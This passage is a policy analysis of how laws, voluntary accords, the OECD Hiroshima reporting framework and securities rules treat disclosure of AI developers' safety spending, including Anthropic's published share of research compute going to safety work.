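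Enforcement could make frameworks less informative. A company's lawyers can remove the risk of breaking a numerical promise by deleting the number, and a promise of "appropriate resources" is very hard to break. The laws don't require any figure, so reputation is a company's only incentive to include one.

A developer can make a precise promise without revealing its budget, because it may redact trade secrets from the published framework if it describes what it removed and why. It must keep the full text for five years. In Illinois, the auditor can read the unredacted version, so a framework there could contain a secret minimum budget that an outsider checks every year.

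SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, whether or not the statement appears in the framework or another official document. A large developer that published an inflated safety budget in a blog post could face a penalty in California if the figure was material and described how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic's published compute share might count as a statement about managing that risk. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect a developer that used a generous but defensible definition of safety work.

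Staff are most likely to notice a broken promise. An evaluator, for example, would know whether the promised compute arrived. California protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

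### What the legislatures narrowed

California's SB 53 once contained the audit requirement that Illinois later adopted. The bill followed SB 1047, which never became law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 after a report commissioned by the governor strongly emphasised transparency. A version summarised in LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models* required annual audits by independent third parties. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September 2025, and the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September does not require audits, though developers must describe how they use third parties.

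Accounts of the bill's successive versions do not list spending disclosure among its main duties. MultiState lists testing procedures, risk assessments and mitigation strategies for the rewritten bill. The digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute for the final version. Summaries can leave out ideas that failed early, so these do not rule out that someone proposed spending disclosure. They suggest, however, that the dispute was over who would check the plans rather than what the plans cost.

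New York's legislature initially used a spending figure, but only to decide which developers its bill covered. The first version applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final version replaced this test with California's definitions, which are based on training compute and revenue.

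Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

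### Federal proposals that count spending

Spending has returned as a coverage test in Congress. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to developers above the familiar 10^26 operations that also pass two financial tests over the previous 36 months:

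| Category | Gross revenues | AI-related development expenditures |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill defines these expenditures as amounts attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". They count regardless of accounting treatment, so a company could not avoid meeting the test by spreading the cost of its chips over several years. Developers would reapply the test on the first day of each month.

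The bill counts security and evaluation, which are at least partly safety work, in the same total as a developer's other costs. A developer that spent $1.05 billion over three years, including $80 million on security and evaluation, would be covered. If the bill excluded those two items, the developer's total would fall to $970 million and it would not be covered, so developers would have a reason to relabel training costs as evaluation. Counting all the costs together removes that incentive, but the total doesn't distinguish this developer from one that spent the same amount overall and only $8 million on security and evaluation.

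The definition could still be useful for spending disclosure, because calculating the share spent on safety requires a total, and the definition provides one in legal wording. But it would not by itself produce accurate figures, because a company far above $10 billion could use a rough estimate to establish that it had passed the threshold.

Anthropic's own proposal for legislation has a similar feature. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds would probably capture Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A company that used the spending test to show it was exempt would have to count its research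 costs, but would not have to separate out the safety part.

The FRONTIER Act's framework rules resemble California's and cover internal governance practices, but they don't require a spending report. They leave some room for one, because an Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and could go beyond the topics listed in the bill. Licensed verification organisations would also assess whether very large developers' governance and risk mitigation were adequate, and could treat a badly understaffed team as a deficiency. These organisations would themselves have to report their funding sources and revenue to show that they are independent of the industry.

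The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This would probably prevent states from later requiring spending disclosure for this purpose. It could also make New York's power to add reporting requirements much less useful, since a regulation issued after the ban might count as a new obligation. SB 53 already gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

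In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral on the day it was introduced. Anthropic's text remains a company's proposal. An earlier attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

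### The White House accord

The newest federal document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms for the companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

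The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment, "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work, engage an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. The commitments do not mention budgets, headcounts or compute. The committee receives reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems. The EU code also requires the board to oversee the allocation of resources.

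The word "empower" is the closest the accord comes to a promise about resources, much as in the Illinois audit, but Illinois will have an auditor who must assess this and an attorney general who can sue. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so two companies could disagree about what an empowered team needs. The signatories agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, which could include a common method for reporting safety resources. They also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the four layers as they stand, developers would have to maintain a safety team and have it audited, but they would not have to disclose its size or budget.

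## The OECD questionnaire and other international commitments

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023, before the White House accord. The code's 11 actions are also "voluntary guidance", but the code mentions safety investment directly and has a reporting system attached. TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* summarises the eighth action as a call for developers to prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks, and investment in effective mitigations.

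This G7 action covers more than the EU's duty to provide adequate resources, which may leave out long-term research. It is also vaguer, because the G7 does not specify what safety should take priority over. A developer that raised its safety share from 2 to 3 per cent and one that spent 30 per cent could both claim to have followed the action.

According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2024 to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD worked on a draft with companies, academics and civil society groups and launched a public questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

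### The questions on research and investment

The sixth of seven sections in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* covers research and investment. It has four free-text questions. In 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaced most of the free text with tick-boxes and yes-or-no questions but kept some space for descriptions.

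| Subject | 2025 question | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and related fields | "How does your organization advance research and investment related to the following", with a list that includes safety, security, interpretability, robustness and fairness | "Does your organization advance research and investment in the following areas?", with eight boxes to tick and a request to describe key initiatives |
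| Proving where content came from | "How does your organization collaborate on and invest in research" on this subject | Yes or no, then a description |
| Joint projects | "Does your organization participate in projects, collaborations, and investments in research" that support AI safety | No separate question; partnerships are an example of an initiative to describe |
| Social and environmental effects | "What research or investment is your organization pursuing to minimize" these risks | Two boxes to tick, then examples |

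None of these questions in either version asks for an amount of money, a number of staff, a quantity of compute or a share of any total. The form does not prevent developers from volunteering such figures.

The tick-boxes make it easier to see which fields a developer works in, but they don't distinguish between very different efforts. A company with 5 interpretability researchers would tick the same box as one with 150. One of the eight boxes, under a heading about AI safety, is for system performance, with accuracy and consistency as examples, and almost every AI company could tick it for ordinary product research.

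The OECD does ask for amounts in one place, at the end of the 2026 section on transparency, where it invites organisations to estimate "the total staff time and annual expenses associated with conducting compliance activities". The question is optional, and the form does not define compliance activities. The OECD most likely wants to know how much work rules and reporting create, not how much a developer spends on making its models safe. A company that spends 2,000 hours a year on compliance paperwork might run a large safety research programme or none at all.

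### What the developers answered

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in April 2025. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's answers to the four questions differ greatly in detail, but none includes a figure for the company's own safety investment.

| Developer | Programmes and research named | Money | Staff or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None directly; refers readers to pages of its Transparency Hub | None | None |
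| OpenAI | Red teaming (simulated attacks on its models), interpretability, fairness and misuse research; grants, fellowships and academic partnerships | No safety budget; a cross-reference leads to a $2 million education fund shared with Microsoft | "Dedicated teams", with no size; no compute |
| Google | Research on new capabilities, emerging risks and misuse; an AI Safety Fund; academic awards | None in these answers; $120 million for AI education and training in another section | None |

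All four answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refer the reader to its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on the company's website. This is efficient because the material is already published there, but Anthropic can edit those pages at any time. A reader who follows the links a year later may find newer text and can't easily tell what Anthropic reported in 2025.

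OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company invests "heavily" in internal research on deploying frontier models safely. It gives more numbers about outsiders than about OpenAI's own staff, reporting that more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o before release. In response to the question about joint safety projects, OpenAI refers to an earlier answer about watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content. That answer includes a $2 million fund for public education and understanding of AI.

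Google instead cites its output of more than 300 papers on "responsible AI". The subjects it lists include health equity, privacy and misinformation as well as dangerous capabilities, so the count covers much more than work on severe risks. Google also cites the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to outside researchers. Its *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* puts the initial pledge at over $10 million, but that was a joint sum from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners, so the figure doesn't show Google's own contribution.

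Most of the sums given are pledges to outside causes. Companies announce these pledges for publicity, while disclosing an internal safety budget would bring less publicity and could invite more criticism. Google gave a figure of "$120 million" in answer to a question about digital literacy that, like the safety questions, did not ask for a sum, so the questionnaire's format alone can't explain why the safety answers have no figures.

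The length of a report also does not indicate the size of a safety programme. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Anthropic's report is short because it consists mostly of references to the company's website.

### The OECD's analysis and the second round

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025 and concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD, 2025). *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary on the OECD's policy website, lists ten findings. The sixth is that investment in AI safety "is growing", with organisations putting resources into cybersecurity, bias detection and fairness evaluation through their own R&D, open-source work and partnerships.

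That finding is poorly supported, because the answers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not show whether safety investment grew or whether its share of total investment rose or fell. This was the first round, so the OECD had no earlier answers to compare, and its questions did not ask how spending had changed. The summary also gives no figure for any year. Safety investment may well have grown, as almost everything at these companies has.

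Five more organisations reported later in 2025, bringing the first round to 25. The second round was larger, with 31 reports dated 2 October 2026 and four more dated November on the OECD's list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere joined them. The next analysis will draw on reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

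### Why the answers are hard to compare

The most visible problem is the use of free-text answers. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reports that the first answers varied widely and attributes this partly to the lack of structure. The 2026 tick-boxes should reduce the variation on yes-or-no questions, but developers still describe their research and investment in free text.

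Even if every developer gave a number, the figures would be hard to compare because developers define safety work differently. Participants in the first round asked for a shared glossary. Google's answer groups its research under "responsible AI", while OpenAI includes robustness, fairness and the prevention of abuse. In another answer, Anthropic writes that it builds frontier models "in order to conduct empirical safety research" and to deploy useful commercial models. Read broadly, that sentence makes part of the cost of training every Claude model a safety expense. Including that cost could produce a figure many times larger than counting only the safety teams' salaries and compute.

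The reports also cover different periods. Anthropic's second report is for the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's and Microsoft's are for the third. This hardly matters for descriptions of procedures, but it would matter for amounts, because spending that quadruples steadily over a year grows by about 41 per cent each quarter.

OECD staff do not verify that an organisation's answers are true. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and the staff then check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. OpenAI's reference to its watermarking answer could pass that test because the field was not empty. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for knowingly giving false information, but a journalist, a rival or an employee would have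 to discover the falsehood. A false statement about catastrophic risk could also lead to a penalty in California.

Participation is voluntary, so the reports do not cover the whole industry. Meta and xAI did not take part in the first round. Participants in that round included a preparatory school in South Korea, and the operator of the Paris metro joined in 2026. The form's question about size is optional, and its largest category is 250 or more employees, so it does not distinguish between developers above that size. Even if a developer gave the size of its safety team, a reader could not use this answer to work out the share of its staff who work on safety.

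### The reasons for a flexible form

The OECD designed the system for this mixed group. Its summary of the first round describes a balance between flexibility, which let frontier developers and small teams use one form, and consistency, which would have made their answers easier to compare. The G7 had asked the OECD to monitor voluntary adoption of a code, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the 2026 version aims to broaden participation. Brookings, the Washington think tank that published the study by Bogen and colleagues, accepts that flexibility widens participation but finds that it limits comparison. It recommends stronger verification.

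Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) notes that leading AI developers also informed the OECD's work. The group supports a common format that each organisation uses at its own discretion. The questionnaire is also meant to be quick to complete, and the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates three to four hours for the original version. That is enough time for a developer to describe its safety programmes, but not to sort a year of compute jobs into safety and other work.

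Participants objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. This objection is reasonable as long as figures are voluntary. A developer that reported a safety share of 4 per cent would look worse than a rival that wrote three pages and gave no number, even if the rival's share was 2 per cent. If every developer had to report a figure, the honest one would no longer be at a disadvantage. But the OECD has no power to compel anyone, and a demanding question might reduce the number of reports.

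Confidentiality is a further obstacle. The OECD publishes each submission in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. A breakdown of compute is both confidential and proprietary, so developers have good reason to omit it.

These reasons better explain why there is no compulsory public figure than why there is no question about amounts at all. The 2026 form already marks which questions suit which kind of organisation, and it recommends the question on training data sources only for model developers. The OECD could add an optional question on safety staff or compute for the same group, without expecting the school or the metro operator to answer it. It may also request "additional non-public supporting information", which could be a way to collect figures that a developer will not publish.

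### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess severe risks from their models, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and publish safety frameworks. They also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the internal governance needed to keep these commitments. This resembles the adequacy duty in the EU code, but no regulator judges what is sufficient. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information, which could easily include budgets.

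Follow-up to the Seoul commitments has centred on the frameworks and thresholds. The OECD's 2026 form cites the commitments in a note to its question on thresholds, but has no question on whether signatories have assigned sufficient resources. Its main question on governance covers who oversees AI risk, from the board downwards, and who is accountable for decisions. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the Seoul text as a related commitment beside the company's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Certification is useful evidence of organised procedures, but it does not show how many people run them.

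China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. They promised to set up teams or organisational structures for managing safety risks, to test their models and to be more transparent. Outsiders can check whether a team exists more easily than whether resources are "sufficient", but a company could meet the promise about teams with only three people.

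Neither text sets a minimum budget, headcount or amount of compute, or requires signatories to publish their figures. There is no known public account of the resources that signatories assigned under either text, so a company could claim to have kept its word whether it doubled its safety team after signing or changed nothing.

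## Anthropic's published safety share of research compute

Anthropic has voluntarily published the safety share of its research compute, which the OECD, Seoul and Chinese texts do not require. In a post of 17 September 2026, it reported how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. About 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13–20 July 2026 went to safety work. Within research led by AI, the safety share was about 12 per cent.

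According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the post for the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to work on the social challenges of frontier AI. Outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements at a separate workshop.

The post appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. Anthropic said it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A future agreement might reserve some compute for safety or limit the share available to AI research agents, and either rule would need a starting figure. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if the industry coordinates.

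### What the two percentages measure

Infobae gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of the safety work counted in the 6 per cent. The R&D total excludes chips that serve customers but appears to include training new models, because Anthropic's caveat that safety research needs less compute compares it with very large training runs. A developer that starts a bigger run will therefore report a lower share even if its safety researchers get all the compute they ask for.

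The 12 per cent is a share of a smaller total, the compute used for AI-led research. The post's separate measure of automation defines AI as "leading" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Reports of the compute figure describe the category more loosely, as research that AI carries out or that AI agents guide.

As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic used 100 units of compute for R&D, including 25 for AI-led research, safety would account for 12 per cent of those 25 units (3 units) and 6 per cent of the total (6 units). The other 3 safety units would come from the remaining 75, a share of 4 per cent. The actual AI-led portion may be quite different, but it can't be much more than half of the total. At 60 units, its safety work alone would use 7.2 units, more than the 6 units for all safety work.

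Anthropic's best-known figure, that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D, can't replace the invented 25 units because it measures work rather than compute and is for August, not the week in July. One AI-led task might use a few chips for an hour, while a single training run uses thousands of chips for weeks.

The safety share may be higher in AI-led research because humans still direct the largest training runs, which would add a lot of capability compute to the research that AI doesn't lead. This is only a guess, and Anthropic's agents may instead do more safety research.

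### How Anthropic sorted the compute

Some computing jobs make a model both safer and more capable. Soni, reporting for Reuters, writes that Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, and that the company called its figures conservative for this reason. Jobs that mainly served safety could presumably count as safety work even if they also made the model more capable.

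Dean and Larsen propose a stricter rule for compute disclosures, which counts a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, however much it also helps safety. Under this rule, Anthropic's safety share would stay the same or fall, assuming the company sorted everything else the same way.

Westover and Sheffield count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because missing real capabilities work would let a company continue research that a limit on capabilities research was meant to slow. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Both rules suit such a limit, but they are less suitable for measuring safety investment, because they leave out mixed work that may be valuable for safety and give almost no weight to small but important interpretability projects.

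The 6 per cent is therefore probably a low estimate of the compute that helped safety, but it could be too high if Anthropic counted as safety work many evaluations that also have commercial uses. For example, a test of how well a model writes software can show whether the model could carry out a cyberattack and whether customers will like it.

Anthropic also had a reason to report a higher figure, since its own is well below the 20 per cent that OpenAI pledged in 2023, and it could have done so by splitting mixed work. Its choice not to makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though it does not show that Anthropic sorted the jobs correctly.

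### How other choices would change the figure

Consider an invented developer that uses 1,000 units of compute for R&D in a week. Safety work takes 60 units, work that serves safety and capability equally takes 100, and other capability work takes 840. Under Anthropic's rule, its safety share is 6 per cent. Each of the other rows in this table changes one choice or circumstance:

| Choice or circumstance (all numbers invented) | Safety compute | Total compute | Safety share |
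|---|---|---|---|
| Count mixed work as capability | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Count half of the mixed work as safety | 110 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Add 400 units that serve customers to the total | 60 | 1,400 | 4.3% |
| Choose a week when a new training run adds 500 units | 60 | 1,500 | 4% |
| Choose a week after a training run ends, with 400 units fewer | 60 | 600 | 10% |

The developer gives its safety researchers the same 60 units in every row. The effect of splitting the mixed work depends on how much of it there is. With 10 units of mixed work instead of 100, the share would rise only to 6.5 per cent. A developer could publish the mixed work as a separate category, so that readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

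Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from Anthropic's share prospectus that training, research and internal use made up at least 66 per cent of its compute costs in the first half of 2026. If the share was similar in the July week, 6 per cent of R&D compute was about 4 per cent of all compute, including compute used to serve customers.

A single week is a weak basis for judging a company whose training runs start and stop. Averaging over several weeks would help, but the method of averaging matters. Suppose the invented developer's R&D total is 1,000 units in the first week, 1,500 in each of the next two and 600 in the fourth, including 60 units for safety every week. The weekly shares are 6, 4, 4 and 10 per cent, which average 6 per cent. But over the month, the developer gave safety 240 of its 4,600 units, or 5.2 per cent. The monthly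 figure is better because it gives each unit of compute the same weight.

Anthropic may have picked the July week for convenience, and nothing suggests that it searched for a favourable one. A developer could remove doubt about the choice by reporting figures for every week, or by letting an outsider choose the week afterwards.

### How readers misread the figures

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported the 6 per cent correctly but mistook the 12 per cent for AI-led research's share of R&D compute. That share matters for judging how far AI has taken over AI research, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with anything up to about 50 per cent.

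Ghaffary, who also gave the wrong total, wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Monitoring is different work from alignment and interpretability research. Another part of the post covers it, describing an automatic system that screens every action of some 30,000 agents before they carry it out. The 6 per cent figure is for all of the R&D and the 12 per cent figure is for one part of it, so presenting them as a range is also misleading.

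Even PyTorchKR's careful summary has a table that describes the measure as safety's share of total compute, though it correctly gives the accompanying figures as shares of R&D compute. These mistakes are easy to make because two of the percentages have nominally the same numerator but different denominators, and a third, the 26 per cent, concerns AI-led work.

A developer can prevent most misreadings by saying, each time it gives a percentage, what that percentage is a share of. Anthropic's result could read: "In the week of 13–20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute we used for AI R&D went to safety work. Of the compute we used for AI-led R&D, about 12 per cent went to safety work." The rule on mixed work should follow directly, since journalists may copy the number without the method. Publishing the share of R&D compute that was AI-led would also help keep readers from mistaking the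 12 per cent for that share.

### Outside checks and later figures

Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations in the company. The evaluators would have similar access to internal processes, systems and data to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute shares.

According to PyTorchKR, outsiders can't check the compute shares without published definitions of the categories and a re-run, on a random sample, of the classifier that sorts the jobs. A re-run can show that Anthropic reported the classifier's results honestly. But if the classifier mistakes product research for safety work, it will probably repeat the mistake, so the evaluators should also sort some jobs by hand.

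Evaluators need not take long to check a developer's claimed safety share if they sample its computing jobs. If they draw 400 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, and find that 6 per cent are safety work, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points either way at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 2,000 jobs, it falls to about 1 point. The smaller sample could expose a claim of 20 per cent by a developer whose real share was 6 per cent, but it could not reliably distinguish 6 per cent from 7 per cent.

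Evaluators must also check that the total is complete. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors have to verify how a company uses the compute they can see and confirm that it has no hidden uses elsewhere. If the invented developer omitted 200 units of rented capability compute from its total of 1,000, its reported safety share would rise from 6 to 7.5 per cent, even if it had classified every visible job correctly.

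Lifland considers verification essential and public disclosure desirable but less necessary. Anthropic began with public disclosure and left verification for later. Even when evaluators get access, the public may not see their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

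Anthropic said publicly that it would publish its measurements regularly. On 25 October, EconoTimes was still reporting the figure for the July week. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company will issue every year, has a chapter on solving the technical problems of AI safety, where an annual figure would fit well. A second figure based on the same definitions would be more useful than the first, because it would begin to show whether safety work is keeping pace with the company's growth. If Anthropic changes its definitions, it will need to recalculate the July share under the new ones, or readers won't know whether the research or the method has changed.

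### Reactions and rival developers' figures

Most of the attention went to the claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of the research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* doubted whether the industry would face anything beyond self-regulation. The same doubt applies to the safety share, since Anthropic can stop publishing it at any time.

Critics have used the post against the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter article by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic's draft AI bill. The list includes the 26 per cent figure and "massive" internal spending of compute on speeding up AI research, but not the 6 per cent that went to safety. A developer that discloses its research spending gives its opponents material to use against it, which is a disadvantage of being the first to disclose.

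Anthropic wants other developers to publish comparable measurements, though according to Business Today it acknowledges that there is no standard method. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and released six, according to Soni. These reports do not cover what OpenAI invests in preventing such behaviour.

OpenAI later published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, explains that perplexity tracks progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. It is hard to compare between developers because they prepare their text differently. The article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thanking OpenAI for sharing "more than Anthropic did". A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity,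 thought perplexity was a better basis for slowing development than compute alone, because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity is not a substitute for a published safety share, because two developers could have equally capable models while one spent ten times as much on safety.

None of this coverage compares Anthropic's 6 per cent with a safety share from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. That is only weak evidence that they have published none, but their earlier record also suggests this. OpenAI and Google gave no such figure to the OECD, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI declined to tell a columnist even how many people they had working on safety.

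Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for withholding a percentage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, and OpenAI published them anyway. A safety share reveals less, because a rival told that 6 per cent of a developer's research compute goes to safety still doesn't know how much compute the developer has.

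## Securities law and Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic published its safety share by choice, but United States securities law determined much of what else it had to disclose when it sold shares to the public. The company listed on 19 November 2026. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.1 trillion, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, which include human extinction. The filing appears to give no amount for safety research, which the disclosure rules help to explain.

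### What a listed company must disclose

Listed companies must disclose a fact only if a rule requires it or if leaving it out would make their other statements misleading. Most of these duties cover only material facts. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. It applied the same test to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

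The main disclosure rules deal with safety spending as follows:

| Part of a filing | What the company must report | Where safety spending might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the business | Products, material effects of regulation, total number of employees | A safety headcount, if the company considers it material |
| Risk factors | The main things that make the shares a risky investment | Warnings about dangers and costs, usually without amounts |
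| Management's discussion of results | Causes of material changes, and known trends likely to affect results | An amount, if safety spending noticeably moved the results |
| Financial statements | Total research and development (R&D) expense, among other costs | Inside the totals |

American accounting rules generally make companies record R&D as an expense when they incur it and disclose the total, but do not require them to break that total down by purpose. Safety spending may also fall under several headings. An interpretability researcher's salary is normally an R&D expense, while the cost of chips that screen customers' requests for misuse may count as a cost of serving customers, and a compliance officer's salary as an administrative expense. Calculating a developer's total safety investment would therefore require adding up parts of each heading. The prospectus's business description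 must cover material capital spending on environmental controls, but there is no equivalent requirement for AI safety.

Management's discussion is the most likely place to find a figure for safety spending, as Anthropic's third-quarter results show. The company moved from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which cites $5.0 billion for compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations. Anthropic disclosed the amount of the donations because they helped turn a profit into a loss. It would probably also have had to disclose a sudden $2 billion increase in safety research costs, but it may never need to mention a safety budget that grows in step with its other spending.

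### When safety spending could be material

Whether Anthropic's safety spending is large enough to matter to investors depends on what it is compared with. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimated that at least 66 per cent of its compute costs went to training, research and internal use. If the published safety share of 6 per cent had applied to all the compute in that 66 per cent, safety compute would have cost roughly $350 million. This is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses for the period, but about half of its operating loss of $693 million. The estimate is crude because it leaves out salaries and applies a share from one week in July to the previous six months.

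Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, warn companies in guidance not to judge materiality by percentages alone. A small misstatement in the accounts can be material if it hides a trend or turns a loss into a profit. To decide whether an event that may never happen is material, the Supreme Court considers both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

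Suppose a developer saves $100 million a year by cutting its tests, and the cut raises its yearly chance of losing $100 billion in a disaster from 1 to 2 per cent. The expected yearly loss grows by $1 billion, ten times the saving. A reasonable investor would want to know about that cut, even at a company worth $1 trillion. But nobody can measure such probabilities well, so a company's lawyers could defend a decision not to disclose it.

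It is easier to judge whether safety spending is material when a developer has made promises about it. A developer that breaks a promise about resources in its California framework faces only a small fine, but it might lose considerable trust, particularly if customers chose the company for its reputation. Safety spending could also become material if a shortage of evaluators delayed an important release, or if a regulator demanded much more testing.

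### The new rules on breaking down expenses

In 2024 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, issued a new standard on reporting expenses. Beginning with annual reports for 2027, public companies will have to show how much of each relevant expense line consists of employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation and purchases of inventory, and describe what remains.

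The standard separates expenses by type of cost rather than by type of work. For example, a developer's $10 billion of R&D expenses might consist of $2 billion in employee compensation, $1 billion in depreciation and $7 billion in other costs, mostly rented compute. The $2 billion would cover both the people who train the next model and the people who test whether it is dangerous. The developer would not have to divide the $7 billion between safety and other research.

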